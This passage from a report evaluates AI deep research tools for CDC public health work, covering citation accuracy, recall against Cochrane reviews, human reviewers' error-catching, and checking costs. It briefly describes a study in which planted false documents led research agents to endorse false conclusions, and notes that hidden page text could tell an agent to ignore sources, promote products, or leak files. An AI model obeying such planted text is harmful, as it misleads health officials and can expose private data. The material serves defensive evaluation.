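CDC has not published an accuracy test of deep research, but other researchers have tested such tools on questions with checkable answers. Some checked citations, some graded whole reports, and others compared the tools' work with systematic reviews, in which experts search for every study on a medical question and weigh the results together. These tests take months to run and write up, so most of the commercial deep research products in them date from 2025. Researchers have usually tested 2026 models as chatbots with web search or inside their own research agents. These setups are similar, but not identical, to what a health department would buy.

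### Recall and precision

Suppose 20 studies are eligible for a review of measles quarantine. A tool lists 20 studies, of which 14 are eligible. Its recall, the share of the eligible studies that it found, is 14 out of 20, or 70%. Its precision, the share of its list that is eligible, is also 70%.

Low recall is harder for a reviewer to fix than low precision. She can read the six irrelevant studies and delete them, but to find the six missing from the report, she has to do the search herself.

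Researchers often combine the two measures into an F1 score, which is twice their product divided by their sum. In this example it is 0.70. The score is low if either measure is low, so a tool with perfect precision and 10% recall would score only 0.18.

### Fabricated and unsupported citations

In a comparison of school exclusion rules, a link to a Texas web page that never existed would be a fabricated citation. Citing the state's real measles guidance for the claim that exclusion lasts 14 days would be an unsupported citation, because the exclusion period in the guidance is 21 days.

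The 2025 tools fabricated a noticeable share of their links. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested the links in reports that ten AI systems had written for 100 research questions. They searched the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, for the dead links and counted any without an archived copy as fabricated. By that measure, OpenAI's deep research tool fabricated 3.5% of its 4,121 links, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research fabricated 13.3% of its 11,309. Another 6.6% of OpenAI's links were dead but had led to real pages.

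Rao and colleagues call these figures lower bounds, which is doubtful. The archive does not save every page, so some of the "fabricated" links may once have worked. A tool can also give the wrong address for a real document.

Dead links are fairly easy to fix. When Rao and colleagues gave three models with web search a small program that tests links, the share of dead links in their answers fell below 1%. For GPT-5.1 it fell from 16.0% to 0.6%. A smaller model, GPT-5 nano, ran the checks but kept proposing links that the program had flagged. A department should still test the links in a medical report, because without the program, 17.4% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's links on health care and medicine were dead, compared with 4.0% on mathematics.

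Unsupported citations are now much more common than fabricated ones. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) reports a test of biomedical agents running on three Chinese models, Qwen3.6, DeepSeek-V4 and GLM-5.1. The agents invented about 35 (0.7%) of 4,863 identifiers, such as article and trial numbers. But about 740 (15.9%) of 4,649 real citations pointed to a paper that did not support the claim, or roughly 20 for every invented identifier. GLM-5.1 had a much higher fabrication rate than the average. About 15% of its identifiers did not exist, and many of these were clinical trial numbers that the model wrote from memory.

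Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) found an even wider gap in *Cited but Not Verified*. The team, from the accounting firm PwC, built a research agent and ran it with 14 models on questions from two public benchmarks. For each of the 11 commercial models, at least 94% of the links worked and at least 80% led to a page on the right topic. But an AI judge that compared the claims with their sources rated only 39% to 77% of them as supported, depending on the model. Claude Opus 4.5 scored highest at 77%, and GPT-5.4 scored 48%.

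These failure rates probably overstate how often citations fail in ordinary use. The judge failed a claim if the source contradicted it, left it out or was unclear. The team's software also assigned each citation to all the uncited sentences before it in a passage, including some that the citation may not have been intended to support. The researchers say they used 130 questions, but every success rate they report is a multiple of one-thirtieth, which suggests that each model answered about 30. They checked 50 to 100 of the judge's decisions by hand. The share of unsupported citations in a commercial deep research report could be nearer to one in six than one in two, but either would be too high for a health advisory.

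The same team also varied how much the agent could search. With at most two tool calls (searches or page visits), GPT-5.4's sources supported 79% of its claims. With up to 150 calls, they supported only 17%. Claude Opus 4.6 fell less, from 80% to 58%. The two-call figures are uncertain because such short searches produce few citations, and the comparison covers only two models. Still, long searches, the main selling point of deep research, made the citations worse in this test. The result gives some indirect support to CDC's advice to split a complex task into smaller prompts, though Onweller and colleagues did not test that.

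Audits can be badly wrong too. The first version of *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) put the rate of fabricated references in survey papers about language models at 17%. Reading the references in 50 surveys from the papers' source files gave a rate of about 0.14%. Nearly all of the original figure came from mistakes in extracting and classifying the references.

### Sources the tool could not open

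A citation audit covers only the sources a report cites, so it cannot reveal that the tool failed to open a document and continued without reporting the failure.

The audits above did not measure how often this happens, but failing to disclose an unread source can change a report's conclusion. Suppose the tool finds six studies of shorter measles quarantines but cannot open two that are behind a paywall. Those two might be the ones that found more outbreaks. If the tool lists them, the epidemiologist can get them from a library. If it summarises the other four without comment, she will reasonably assume that it read everything it found, and checking the four citations may reveal no errors.

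A department can ask for a list of the sources that the tool could not open, and compare that list with the activity history.

### Grading whole reports

DeepResearch Bench, the most widely used test of whole reports, has 100 tasks in 22 fields. According to *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026), an AI judge grades each report on coverage, depth of analysis, readability and how well it follows the instructions. The judge weights these criteria differently for each task and scores the report against a reference report. *A Hierarchical Tree-based approach for creating Configurable and Static Deep Research Agent* (2025) reports that OpenAI's tool scored 46.45.

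Those four qualities do not include accuracy. The benchmark measures citations separately, and a report can score well on quality but poorly on citations. Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research had one of the benchmark's top quality scores and also the highest rate of fabricated links among the ten systems that Rao and colleagues audited. A reader with no reason to open the links might well have counted its reports among CDC's 94% "successful" ones.

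Newer benchmarks use more specific criteria. ResearchRubrics has 101 prompts and 2,593 expert-written criteria, about 26 per prompt, according to the *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2026). For the measles comparison, one criterion might be that the report gives Iowa's exclusion period as 21 days after the last case. An AI model still grades the report, but on much narrower questions than whether the analysis is deep.

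*DRBench Pro* (November 2026) measures how much of the expected content a report covers on professional research tasks. OpenAI's o3 Deep Research, probably close to the version CDC tried, scored 52%, Perplexity's tool 47% and Alibaba's Qwen 38%. OpenAI's tool scored higher on depth (58%) than on breadth (48%), so its reports seem to have handled the points they raised fairly well but missed many others. On a sample of 24 tasks, the free tool Open Deep Research, running on the newer and cheap DeepSeek V4 Flash, scored higher than OpenAI's. The sample is small, but the result suggests that a department should not assume the best-known product is still the best. Coverage, like recall, does not measure how much of the rest of a report is wrong.

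Readers tend to find the drafts good. *Deep Research Agents*, a 2026 review of their use in medicine, describes a comparison in which three tools each wrote a literature review about signs of disease in the eye. OpenAI's draft was the most compelling, and non-experts could hardly tell it from a human-written review. This supports using the tool for first drafts, but it also means that a county official can't judge a report's accuracy by how professional it looks.

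### Finding the eligible studies

*Comparing Manual and ChatGPT Deep Research on Systematic Search and Selection*, an early test from 2025, compared ChatGPT's Deep Research with a manual search of PubMed, the main index of medical papers, on a question about dental implants. The human reviewers found 23 relevant articles. The tool included 13, two of which were irrelevant or did not exist. That gives a recall of 48% and a precision of 85%.

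The tool took 19 minutes, while the two reviewers took 13 and 15 hours. But anyone who needed all 23 articles would still have had to do most of the manual search. The test also covered only one question in one field.

Newer models find more. Liu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Do AI chatbots find what experts would?*, a team led from the National Institutes of Health, chose 20 reviews published in mid-2026 by Cochrane, an organisation known for rigorous systematic reviews. The reviews were too recent for the models to have seen in training. Each of three chatbots with web search answered each question 12 times, four times each for a user who claimed to be a patient, a clinician or a researcher. An author then checked by hand which of the studies in each answer matched Cochrane's list:

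| Chatbot | Studies listed per answer | Recall | Share of listed studies that Cochrane included |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.5) | 15.8 | 63% | 65% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12.3 | 37% | 52% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.9 | 17% | 69% |

The last column slightly understates precision, because some of the other studies may have been eligible ones that Cochrane's reviewers missed or that came out after their search.

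In a 2024 study that Liu and colleagues cite, three older models had recall of at most 14% and made up between 29% and 91% of their references. In the 2026 test, only 23 of about 7,700 citations matched no real publication, and all 23 came from Claude.

Repeating the search helped only a little. ChatGPT's 12 answers to each question together contained 69% of the eligible studies, and all 36 answers from the three chatbots contained 74%. The chatbots tended to miss small trials, which may be the only studies available for a rare disease or a new intervention. The typical study they found had 195 participants, and the typical study they all missed had 97.

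Users who introduced themselves as researchers got 43% of the eligible studies on average, compared with 36% for those who introduced themselves as patients. This difference fits CDC's view that prompts matter, but the choice of chatbot mattered far more.

CDC warns departments about sources behind paywalls. Liu and colleagues found no significant link between free access to a study and whether a chatbot found it, after allowing for the study's size, age and citations. A paywall may still stop a chatbot from reading a study it has found, which the test did not measure.

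Liu and colleagues chose not to test the chatbots' Deep Research modes, which search for longer and might find more, but they list such a test as future work. Their study also covered only twenty reviews, and the chatbots may have gotten some of the answers from earlier editions of the same reviews.

### Reaching the same conclusion

A tool could find every relevant study and still misstate what the studies show. Jung, Viana Diniz and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?*, using 268 Cochrane reviews published after January 2025. They turned each review's objectives into a question and asked the agent for a one-paragraph conclusion. Software split the paragraph into single statements, and an AI judge, GPT-5.4 mini, compared them with the review. Precision was roughly the share of the agent's statements that the review supported, with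 a penalty for contradictions. Recall was the share of the review's conclusions that the agent's paragraph covered.

Agents with open web access often looked up the Cochrane review, even when instructed not to use it, so the researchers also ran a "clean-room" version of the test with a filter that blocked the review and later articles that might repeat its findings. OpenAI's o3-deep-research had the highest F1 score in both versions, 0.508 with open access and 0.337 in the clean room.

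Which score matters more depends on the question. If Cochrane has already reviewed the question, a health department would want the tool to find that review (and could read it without the tool). CDC recommends deep research for literature on "emerging health threats", where a good review is unlikely to exist, so the clean-room score is the better guide.

Newer models have improved, though not by much. In September 2026 the researchers ran seven recent models through the clean-room test on 185 newer reviews. The best and worst of these are below, along with Claude Opus 5.5, which had the highest recall:

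| Model | Reviews | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-deep-research | 268 | 0.441 | 0.342 | 0.337 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 185 | 0.440 | 0.450 | 0.411 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 180 | 0.264 | 0.481 | 0.312 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 185 | 0.300 | 0.372 | 0.299 |

(The F1 scores are averages over reviews, so readers cannot calculate them from the other columns.) GPT-6.1 Sol covered more of the experts' conclusions than OpenAI's older tool, with about the same precision. The two tools were tested on different reviews, so the size of the gain is uncertain. These results predate GPT-6.2. Updated results may appear on the SciConBench website, where the team adds new reviews every month and tests the latest model from each of seven laboratories.

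The scores make the tools look worse than they are. The judge saw only the review's abstract and plain-language summary, so a true statement that appears in neither would lower the precision. When GPT-5.1 answered without web access, 59% of its statements had no support in the review, but only 4% contradicted it. The agents also wrote at length, with about 30 statements in the average o3-deep-research paragraph in the clean room, compared with about 11 in the experts' conclusions.

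Depending on the system, between 45% and 84% of the paragraphs contained at least one statement that contradicted the review. GPT-5.1's paragraphs averaged 47 statements, so its 4% error rate comes to nearly two contradictions per paragraph on average.

The grading is reasonably sound. Two doctors who marked a sample agreed with each other 69% of the time on precision and 83% on recall, and the AI judge agreed with them about as often. The experts' own conclusions scored 0.95 when the researchers submitted them as an answer. But nobody has asked human experts to answer the same questions from scratch, so it is unclear how far 0.411 is below the score a competent epidemiologist would get.

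Jung and colleagues examined 20 runs more closely and found mistakes in combining the evidence in 18 and in finding or choosing sources in six. Some agents treated "very uncertain" evidence as solid, and some gave effect sizes that appeared in none of their sources.

*EvidenceAgentBench* (2026) also used Cochrane reviews for comparison, but it let agents read the latest review, which the clean-room filter blocked. This difference may explain why its results seem to conflict with the earlier ones. Its agents, which ran on models that anyone can download, failed mostly when they did not find the latest review. Even when they found it, they tended to overstate its conclusions. These results are provisional because physicians have not finished checking the scoring criteria, and the AI judges disagreed on one penalty that was enough to change which agents could be ranked.

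Since both tests found overstatement, a reviewer should check that each claim matches its source in strength, as well as in topic and numbers. For example, a report could cite the same study for "shorter quarantine may make little difference" and for "shorter quarantine is safe", although the second claim is stronger.

### Web pages that mislead the tool

CDC considers free access to public sources an advantage of deep research. But anyone can publish on the open web, so a tool that reads hundreds of pages will probably encounter some false ones.

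*Is Deep Research Reliable?* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether false documents can lead deep research tools to endorse false conclusions. For each of 100 research tasks, the researchers chose a false conclusion and had an AI model write documents supporting it, in the style of papers, news stories, blogs and social media posts. They added these to the search results of two open-source research agents, each running on three different models, and also tested Gemini Deep Research. No report endorsed the false conclusion without a false document, but an average of 54.7% did when one was present.

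A false document's position in the search results had little effect. In the open-source agents, adoption was 66% when false documents appeared near the top and 65% when they appeared near the bottom. A document had much more effect if it arrived just before the agent wrote its report. Telling the agent to verify claims, or having a second agent check the finished report, reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

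The test measures how a tool handles a false page, but the risk in practice also depends on how often it finds one. Some of the false conclusions concerned methods or events that do not exist, so the real web may have contained little to contradict them. The same model, DeepSeek-V4 Pro, wrote the documents, graded the reports and powered some of the agents, which is also not ideal. But even if the true rate were a quarter of 54.7%, it would be a serious weakness in a field with as much organised misinformation as vaccination.

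A page can also contain instructions aimed at the agent, perhaps in text hidden from human visitors, telling it to ignore other sources or recommend a product. Zhu and colleagues did not test such attacks. If the agent only reads public pages, the likely damage is a slanted report. If it can also read private files or send messages, a malicious page might get it to leak or change something.

Limiting the search to chosen websites helps with both problems. A county comparing school exclusion rules could restrict the tool to the six states' official sites and miss very little. That would not work for CDC's sample prompt on outbreak news and "local sentiment", because the tool would have to search the kinds of pages where false claims about a disease are most common.

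### Legal scans and the rest of CDC's lists

CDC recommends using deep research to study public health law across states, but there does not seem to be a published test of this use. The closest is a test of legal AI tools on unemployment insurance. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri et al., 2026) used 1,647 yes-or-no questions about whether a state has a particular rule. The answer key came from a survey that lawyers at the US Department of Labor spend more than six months a year compiling.

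Two commercial products marketed for fifty-state surveys did badly. Westlaw AI was right 58% of the time and Lexis+ AI 64%, when answering "yes" to every question would have scored 50%. Westlaw AI found 91% of the rules, but half of its "yes" answers were wrong. Lexis+ AI's "yes" answers were more often right, but it found only 29% of the rules. In a measles comparison, a wrong "yes" would credit a state with an exclusion power it lacks, and a missed rule would leave out a power the state has.

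STARA, a tool some of the same researchers had built for statutory research, reached 83%. The researchers found that many of its apparent mistakes were actually the government's errors. For example, the Department of Labor listed ten states with self-employment assistance programmes or laws authorising them, and STARA found five more. Correcting for such errors raised STARA's accuracy to 92%. The researchers did not correct the commercial tools' scores in the same way, so the 92% is not comparable with their 58% and 64%.

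STARA's design may explain much of its success. It goes through all of a state's code on a subject and keeps each provision together with its definitions and cross-references. A deep research tool picks pages from a web search, so it could easily miss a conflicting section like the one in Idaho's medical freedom law. The systems' errors in this test included confusing related legal concepts and misreading exceptions, which supports CDC's advice to leave interpreting laws to lawyers.

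The tests bear on the other entries in CDC's lists unevenly:

| Entry | CDC's advice | Evidence from the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive literature review | Avoid | Supports CDC |
| First drafts | Use | Supports CDC, if someone checks the sources |
| Literature synthesis | Use | Supports it for finding some of the studies, contradicts it for drawing conclusions |
| Open public sources | Use | Mixed, because false pages can mislead the tool |
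| Policy and legal scans | Use | No direct test, and poor results from commercial legal tools |
| Interpreting laws | Avoid | Indirect support |
| Comparing programmes | Use | No direct test |
| Strategic planning and public messages | Use | No direct test |

Of the gaps in the last two rows, the one for public messages is more worrying than the one for strategic plans. A strategic plan has no single right answer, and the staff who will carry it out can argue with a draft. But an agent that turns "may reduce" into "reduces" in a literature summary would probably do the same in a leaflet, whose readers won't have the study in front of them. A health department could test this cheaply by having the tool draft messages from ten Cochrane reviews and asking an epidemiologist to mark every claim that is stronger than the evidence.

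## Whether expert review catches the errors

CDC's main safeguard against bad deep research reports is a qualified person who checks them before use. In recent tests, about one citation in six did not support its claim, so the quality of the final document depends heavily on how many of those errors reviewers find. CDC has not published what share they catch, but other researchers have measured this for similar work.

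### Specialists checking deep research reports

In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) ran the experiment closest to what CDC recommends. They had PhD students in fields such as public health and environmental engineering each write six research questions in an area where they had already published. Three deep research tools, including OpenAI's and Google's, wrote reports answering the questions. Each student picked the three reports they felt most confident about and judged roughly 40 claims from each.

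About a quarter of the claims were hidden tests. For most of these, the researchers took a real sentence from the reports and introduced a typical mistake, such as citing the wrong paper or dropping a qualifier. The students knew there were hidden tests and that their full pay depended on passing them.

The students got 60.8% of the 143 tests right, less than the 84% they would have scored by rejecting every claim, since 120 of the tests contained a planted error. They caught between 53% and 73% of the planted errors, depending on how many of the 23 sound claims they accepted.

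The sample was small. There were 15 reports, three per student, so there were probably five students, and probably only one of them was in public health. A state epidemiologist with 20 years' experience might do better, although the researchers found in a pilot that senior academics were often less attuned to fine details. The students also had to judge each claim against the wider literature, which is harder than comparing it with its cited source, but CDC asks for something similar when it tells reviewers to verify conclusions.

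In the next round, an AI agent checked each claim and gave its own verdict with evidence. When the agent disagreed with a student, the student decided whether to change their verdict. The students' score rose to 80.4%, then reached 90.9% over two later rounds with stronger agents. The first agent was right on about 73% of the tests, so the students and the agent did better together than either did alone. When that agent disagreed with a student who had been right, the student changed their verdict in only about 4 of 23 cases.

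Some of the improvement may have come from the extra time, since no group of students looked again without the agent. The method also could not catch errors that the student and the agent agreed on, because nobody reopened those claims. In the first round with an agent, both were wrong on 11% of the tests.

### Physicians checking AI drafts

Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes a 2025 simulation in which doctors did worse. Twenty primary care physicians reviewed 18 AI-written replies to patients, four of which contained serious errors. One gave outdated COVID-19 vaccination guidance, an error that could just as easily appear in a health department's leaflet. Another treated a child's diabetic emergency as a stomach bug.

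PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that only one of 20 physicians caught the errors in all four faulty AI-generated drafts. At least 13 missed each error, and on average the physicians missed two thirds of the faulty drafts. Between 35% and 45% sent each faulty draft unedited. Afterwards, 90% said they trusted the AI's performance.

Reviewers can do far better than that. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* describes six emergency physicians who wrote discharge notes from AI drafts. One draft recorded a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six removed the error, and the least experienced left it in. That is a single error, but *For the record*, a review of AI note-taking in health care, reports that on a larger scale, human review cut clinically significant errors in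 speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%.

The most likely explanation is that a doctor checking a note about a consultation already has the facts. If the draft mentions a splint, she can check that against her memory or the chart. People who use a deep research tool, by contrast, are usually asking about something they do not know. No experiment seems to have compared the two situations directly, but if this explanation is right, CDC's advice to have an expert check the output is soundest for subjects the expert could almost have written about from memory.

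*For the record* also points out that omissions are harder to catch than inventions. In the patient-message simulation, only five of the 20 physicians spotted the missed diabetic emergency. In a deep research report, the equivalent error is a study the tool never found.

Experience helps reviewers catch AI errors, but not enough to rely on. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an earlier experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The radiologists were categorizing images rather than reviewing written reports, and an error rate of 12 in 40 is high,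 so the exact figures will not carry over.

General training in AI does not remove the problem either. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, researchers gave physicians fictitious cases and optional advice from ChatGPT. All 44 had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Those who received advice with planted errors still scored significantly lower than those who received sound advice. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may have helped somewhat.

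### Warnings, links and belief in the tool

A warning about a particular answer seems to help. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested this with 72 AI-trained physicians in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Each physician worked through six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1 available, and the advice for three of the cases contained deliberate errors. Half the physicians also saw how accurate ChatGPT is on a standard test, plus a percentage and a traffic light for each case. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half, though the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.4 to 13.9.

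The trial does not separate the effect of the general accuracy figure from that of the traffic light. The traffic light averaged ratings from three other language models, so it would show green for a mistake that all three shared. Still, a health department could copy the idea cheaply by having a second model rate each claim in a report before the expert reviews it.

The case for general disclaimers is weaker. For *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,503 US adults in May 2025. People disliked general warnings that AI makes mistakes and responded better to guidance to check the results. About three quarters of those who answered a question on checking said they do it at least some of the time. The respondents were members of the public describing their own habits, and checking "some of the time" falls well short of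 CDC's standard.

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) explains that linked sources could help readers catch errors, if they click and find the mistake, or hinder them, if they treat the link as a sign of quality and never click. The students in the DeepFact experiment were checking reports from tools that cite their sources, and they still missed many of the planted errors. The AI checker gave them a specific objection with evidence for it, which was more useful than a link.

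How well reviewers catch errors probably depends as much on what they believe about the tool as on what they see on the screen. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) tested this with an AI model that reviewed short financial briefs drafted by another model. When the reviewer was told that the drafts contained errors ten times less often than they really did, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief. It let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of the briefs, compared with none when it had the true rate. The experiment did not test people, but an epidemiologist who had heard that 94% of CDC's trial prompts gave "high-quality reports", and took that for an accuracy rate, might well check less carefully too.

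*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* reports that, in everyday use, physicians left 143 of 960 AI-written clinic notes (14.9%) unedited. Some of those notes may have needed no changes, but an edit log cannot show whether a physician read a note carefully or just clicked "approve".

### Two failures in 2025

The best-known failure came from HHS, CDC's parent department. In May 2025, HHS Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. released the "Make America Healthy Again" report on children's health. *How fake citations appeared in RFK Jr.’s MAHA report* (Tuquero, 2025) recounts that the news outlet NOTUS then found at least seven bad citations, including four to papers that do not exist and three that misdescribed real ones. The Washington Post found that at least 37 of the 522 footnotes were repeats and that some links contained a marker that ChatGPT users have seen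 in its output.

The White House press secretary blamed "formatting issues", but the corrections changed the substance of a claim. The first version stated that 25–40% of mild asthma cases were overprescribed drugs, and cited a nonexistent article by a real lung specialist, who told NOTUS that the claim overgeneralised his research. The revised version dropped the figures and referred only to "evidence of overprescription" of one type of drug.

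The marker is good evidence that someone used ChatGPT for at least part of the sourcing. It does not show how much of the text AI wrote. The press secretary referred questions about AI to HHS, which did not reply to Tuquero.

In June 2025, a presentation prepared for CDC's vaccine advisers also cited a study that does not exist. People suspected AI there too, but nobody has shown that it was used, and a person can produce a false reference by garbling a real one.

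A non-expert could have caught the fake references in the Kennedy report. One had a digital identifier that led to an error page, and a journal volume and issue number that led to a different article. Anyone who clicked the link would have known within a minute. Either nobody checked, or someone did and the report went out anyway. The first explanation calls for more reviewers, and the second for reviewers with the power to stop publication. HHS has not said which applies.

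Cases like these show that false citations can get through the clearance process for a prominent federal health document. They can't be used to estimate an error rate, because nobody knows how many other documents HHS staff wrote with AI, how many of those were reviewed, or how many errors reviewers removed before publication. Journalists also look much harder at a controversial report from a cabinet secretary than at a county's summary of school rules, where a false citation could go unnoticed for years.

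### The Lancet audit

In a much larger count, published in *The Lancet* in May 2026, Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and four colleagues audited about 2.5 million biomedical papers published from January 2023 to February 2026. University of Eastern Finland's *International AI-assisted audit finds fabricated references* (2026) gives the full citation for their research letter.

The team's software compared each reference with the bibliographic record for its identifier, according to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026). When the two did not match, the software filtered out likely false alarms and searched for the title in four databases, including PubMed and Google Scholar. The team counted a reference as fabricated if none of the databases had its title.

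Of 97.1 million references that the team could verify, 4,046 were fabricated, spread over 2,810 papers. The share of papers with at least one rose quickly:

| Period | Papers with a fabricated reference |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 1 in 2,828 |
| 2025 | 1 in 458 |
| First seven weeks of 2026 | 1 in 277 |

That is about a tenfold rise. News reports called it twelvefold, probably because they counted references per 10,000 papers, and some papers have several. Review articles, which health departments are especially likely to rely on, had a rate 57% higher than other papers.

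The count could be too high or too low. The software's precision was 91%, so perhaps 360 of the 4,046 were false alarms. But the team could not verify 29 million of the papers' 126 million references, and fakes may well be more common among those. In Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026), Ella Flemyng of Cochrane said that the letter lacked "considerable details about the methods". AI is one possible cause, but Topaz's team also found signs of paper mills, which are businesses that sell fraudulent manuscripts.

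All of these papers had named authors, and most had presumably been peer reviewed. But checking references is not a standard part of peer review, so the audit mostly shows what happens when each person assumes that someone else has checked. At the time of the audit, publishers had taken no action on more than 98% of the affected papers.

The audit of 2.5 million papers does not show how well review catches fabricated references. If authors and editors catch half of them, about 1 paper in 139 contained one before review. If they catch 90%, about 1 in 28 did. Either way, 1 in 277 published papers would still have one. Calculating a catch rate requires counting errors both before and after review, so the small experiments are more informative on this point.

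Mohammad Hosseini, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, told Retraction Watch that fabricated references are the "tip of the iceberg". He considers inaccurate or biased citations to real papers a bigger problem, which researchers can barely detect. The tests of deep research tools are consistent with his view.

### What it costs to check 40 citations

Suppose a deep research report has 40 citations and each is 95% likely to be right, independently of the others. The chance that all 40 are right is 0.95 to the 40th power, or about 13%. On average two will be wrong, and the reviewer does not know which ones.

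Assuming that each citation has a 95% chance of being supported is generous. If one in six is unsupported, the chance of a report with no errors is below one in a thousand. If 99% are supported, it is 67%. Errors are probably not independent, because one early mistake can make several later citations wrong. At the same overall error rate, that would make error-free reports more common but leave more errors in the others.

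At three minutes per citation, checking all 40 takes two hours. Hoppe said CDC staff commonly spend three to four hours on such research by hand. With 20 minutes to write the prompt, and assuming that the user does other work while the tool runs, the result depends almost entirely on how long each check takes:

| Time per citation | Total checking time | Against a 3-hour job | Against a 4-hour job |
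|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 40 minutes | saves 2 hours | saves 3 hours |
| 3 minutes | 2 hours | saves 40 minutes | saves 1 hour 40 minutes |
| 5 minutes | 3 hours 20 minutes | loses 40 minutes | saves 20 minutes |
| 17 minutes | 11 hours 20 minutes | loses 8 hours 40 minutes | loses 7 hours 40 minutes |

The tool stops saving time on the three-hour job when checking each citation takes four minutes, and on the four-hour job when it takes five and a half. One minute is enough to see that a link works and leads to the right topic. Three minutes might be enough to find the relevant sentence in a short web page, but probably not in a 40-page study.

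The last row comes from the DeepFact experiment. Huang and colleagues report more than 400 expert-hours for 944 claims, or about 25 minutes per claim across all rounds. The first round took roughly two thirds of that time, or about 17 minutes per claim. The experts searched the literature as well as opening the cited source, so the figure is closer to the time needed to meet CDC's full standard than to the time needed to check a citation.

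A report may still contain errors after two hours of checking. If the reviewer catches a third of the errors, as the physicians did, the chance that none remain rises only from 13% to 26%. If she catches 60%, it rises to 45%. To raise it above 80%, she would have to catch about nine errors in ten.

She can save time by checking only the claims she intends to use. If 12 of the 40 citations matter for the decision, checking them takes 36 minutes, and she can delete the rest of the report. She could also use an AI checker first and then spend her two hours on the disputed claims. Huang and colleagues' own agent cost $1.16 per claim, or about $46 for all 40, and was right 83% of the time.

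Research by hand contains mistakes too. According to CIDRAP, Topaz's team cites reviews that found errors in about one in four references in medical journals. A fair trial would put reports researched with the tool and reports researched by hand through the same blind audit. Lijo argues for doing this and for reporting the "break-even" cost of an error alongside the time saved. Suppose the tool saves an hour per report but, in one report out of ten, lets through an error that research by hand would have avoided. Over ten reports, the tool saves time overall only if that error takes less than ten hours to correct. Correcting a wrong date in an internal memo would probably take less than that, but correcting a wrong exclusion period in a letter to every parent in a county might take longer.

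Time savings in professional work have been modest so far. Lijo cites OpenAI's GDPval, a test on professional tasks, in which GPT-5 made experts 1.12 to 1.39 times as fast, including the time they spent reviewing its output and redoing whatever failed. That saves about 20 to 60 minutes on a three-and-a-half-hour job. GPT-5 is more than a year old and newer models should need less redoing, but someone still has to review their output.

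### Who will do the checking

CDC has fewer people to check work than it did two years ago. It has lost just over a quarter of its federal employees since January 2025, according to an article by Michigan State University epidemiologist Candice Johnson, republished in POZ (2026). HHS eliminated the positions of more than 1,000 of them. The department also closed CDC's digital media teams, which would have known the agency's web content well, and cut much of its acquisitions staff, who would normally handle contracts, including those with AI vendors.

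Johnson's team surveyed CDC workers between February and April 2026. Of the 605 who answered a question about emergencies, 604 said the administration's changes had reduced the agency's capacity to respond to them. Among current employees, 85% said they were burning out.

The survey does not show that 99.8% of CDC's staff agree. The team recruited through employee and alumni groups, LinkedIn and professional networks, so people who were angry about the cuts were probably more likely to see the survey and fill it in. About three in ten respondents had already left the agency. The 433 current employees who responded equal about 4% of the 10,000 people CDC counts as users of its chatbot. Johnson, who worked at CDC until 2020, is open about her concern for the agency. The question was about emergencies, so the answers are only indirect evidence on whether a toxicologist has two hours to check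 a report. The loss of a quarter of the workforce is stronger evidence, and it does not depend on the survey.

On 22 October, Heckman (2026) reported in *CDC hiring plan and more permanent leadership coming soon, director tells staff* that the agency's leaders were close to finishing a plan to replenish its staff, though employees had been hearing similar messages since March. Even if CDC carries out the plan quickly, new staff will need time to learn the work before they can reliably spot a wrong claim about it.

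A supporter of the strategy could reply that AI itself frees time for review, and there is some evidence for this. *A foundation model for human-AI collaboration in medical literature mining* describes a pilot in which two medical researchers extracted data from clinical trial papers, half the time with an AI's answers in front of them. With the AI, they took 83 seconds per item instead of 114, including the checking, and their accuracy rose from 0.80 to 0.85. *Cutting chart-review time and improving database accuracy in inflammatory bowel disease* reports a similar result for patient records. A person scanning many notes may stop early or overlook a mention that the software finds.

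In both studies, though, the reviewer had a narrow question and the relevant documents available. That is much closer to the task with CDC's 4,500 grant reports than to an open-ended search. For freer text, by contrast, Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports that errors and unnecessary detail in AI-drafted messages can leave physicians with more editing to do.

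CDC's own figures give the reply only limited support. If the chatbot saves 41,460 hours a year, that would be enough time to check more than 20,000 deep research reports at two hours each. But the savings are spread across users, at about five minutes a week each. A programmer's spare five minutes will not help the one remaining specialist in a rare infection, who may have lost two colleagues and now has their reports to check as well. The hours saved equal the work of about 20 full-time employees, while more than 1,000 positions were eliminated.

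The reply is sound only if managers set aside part of the saved time for checking and give that time to people with the right knowledge. CDC has not announced any such arrangement.

### What CDC tells the public

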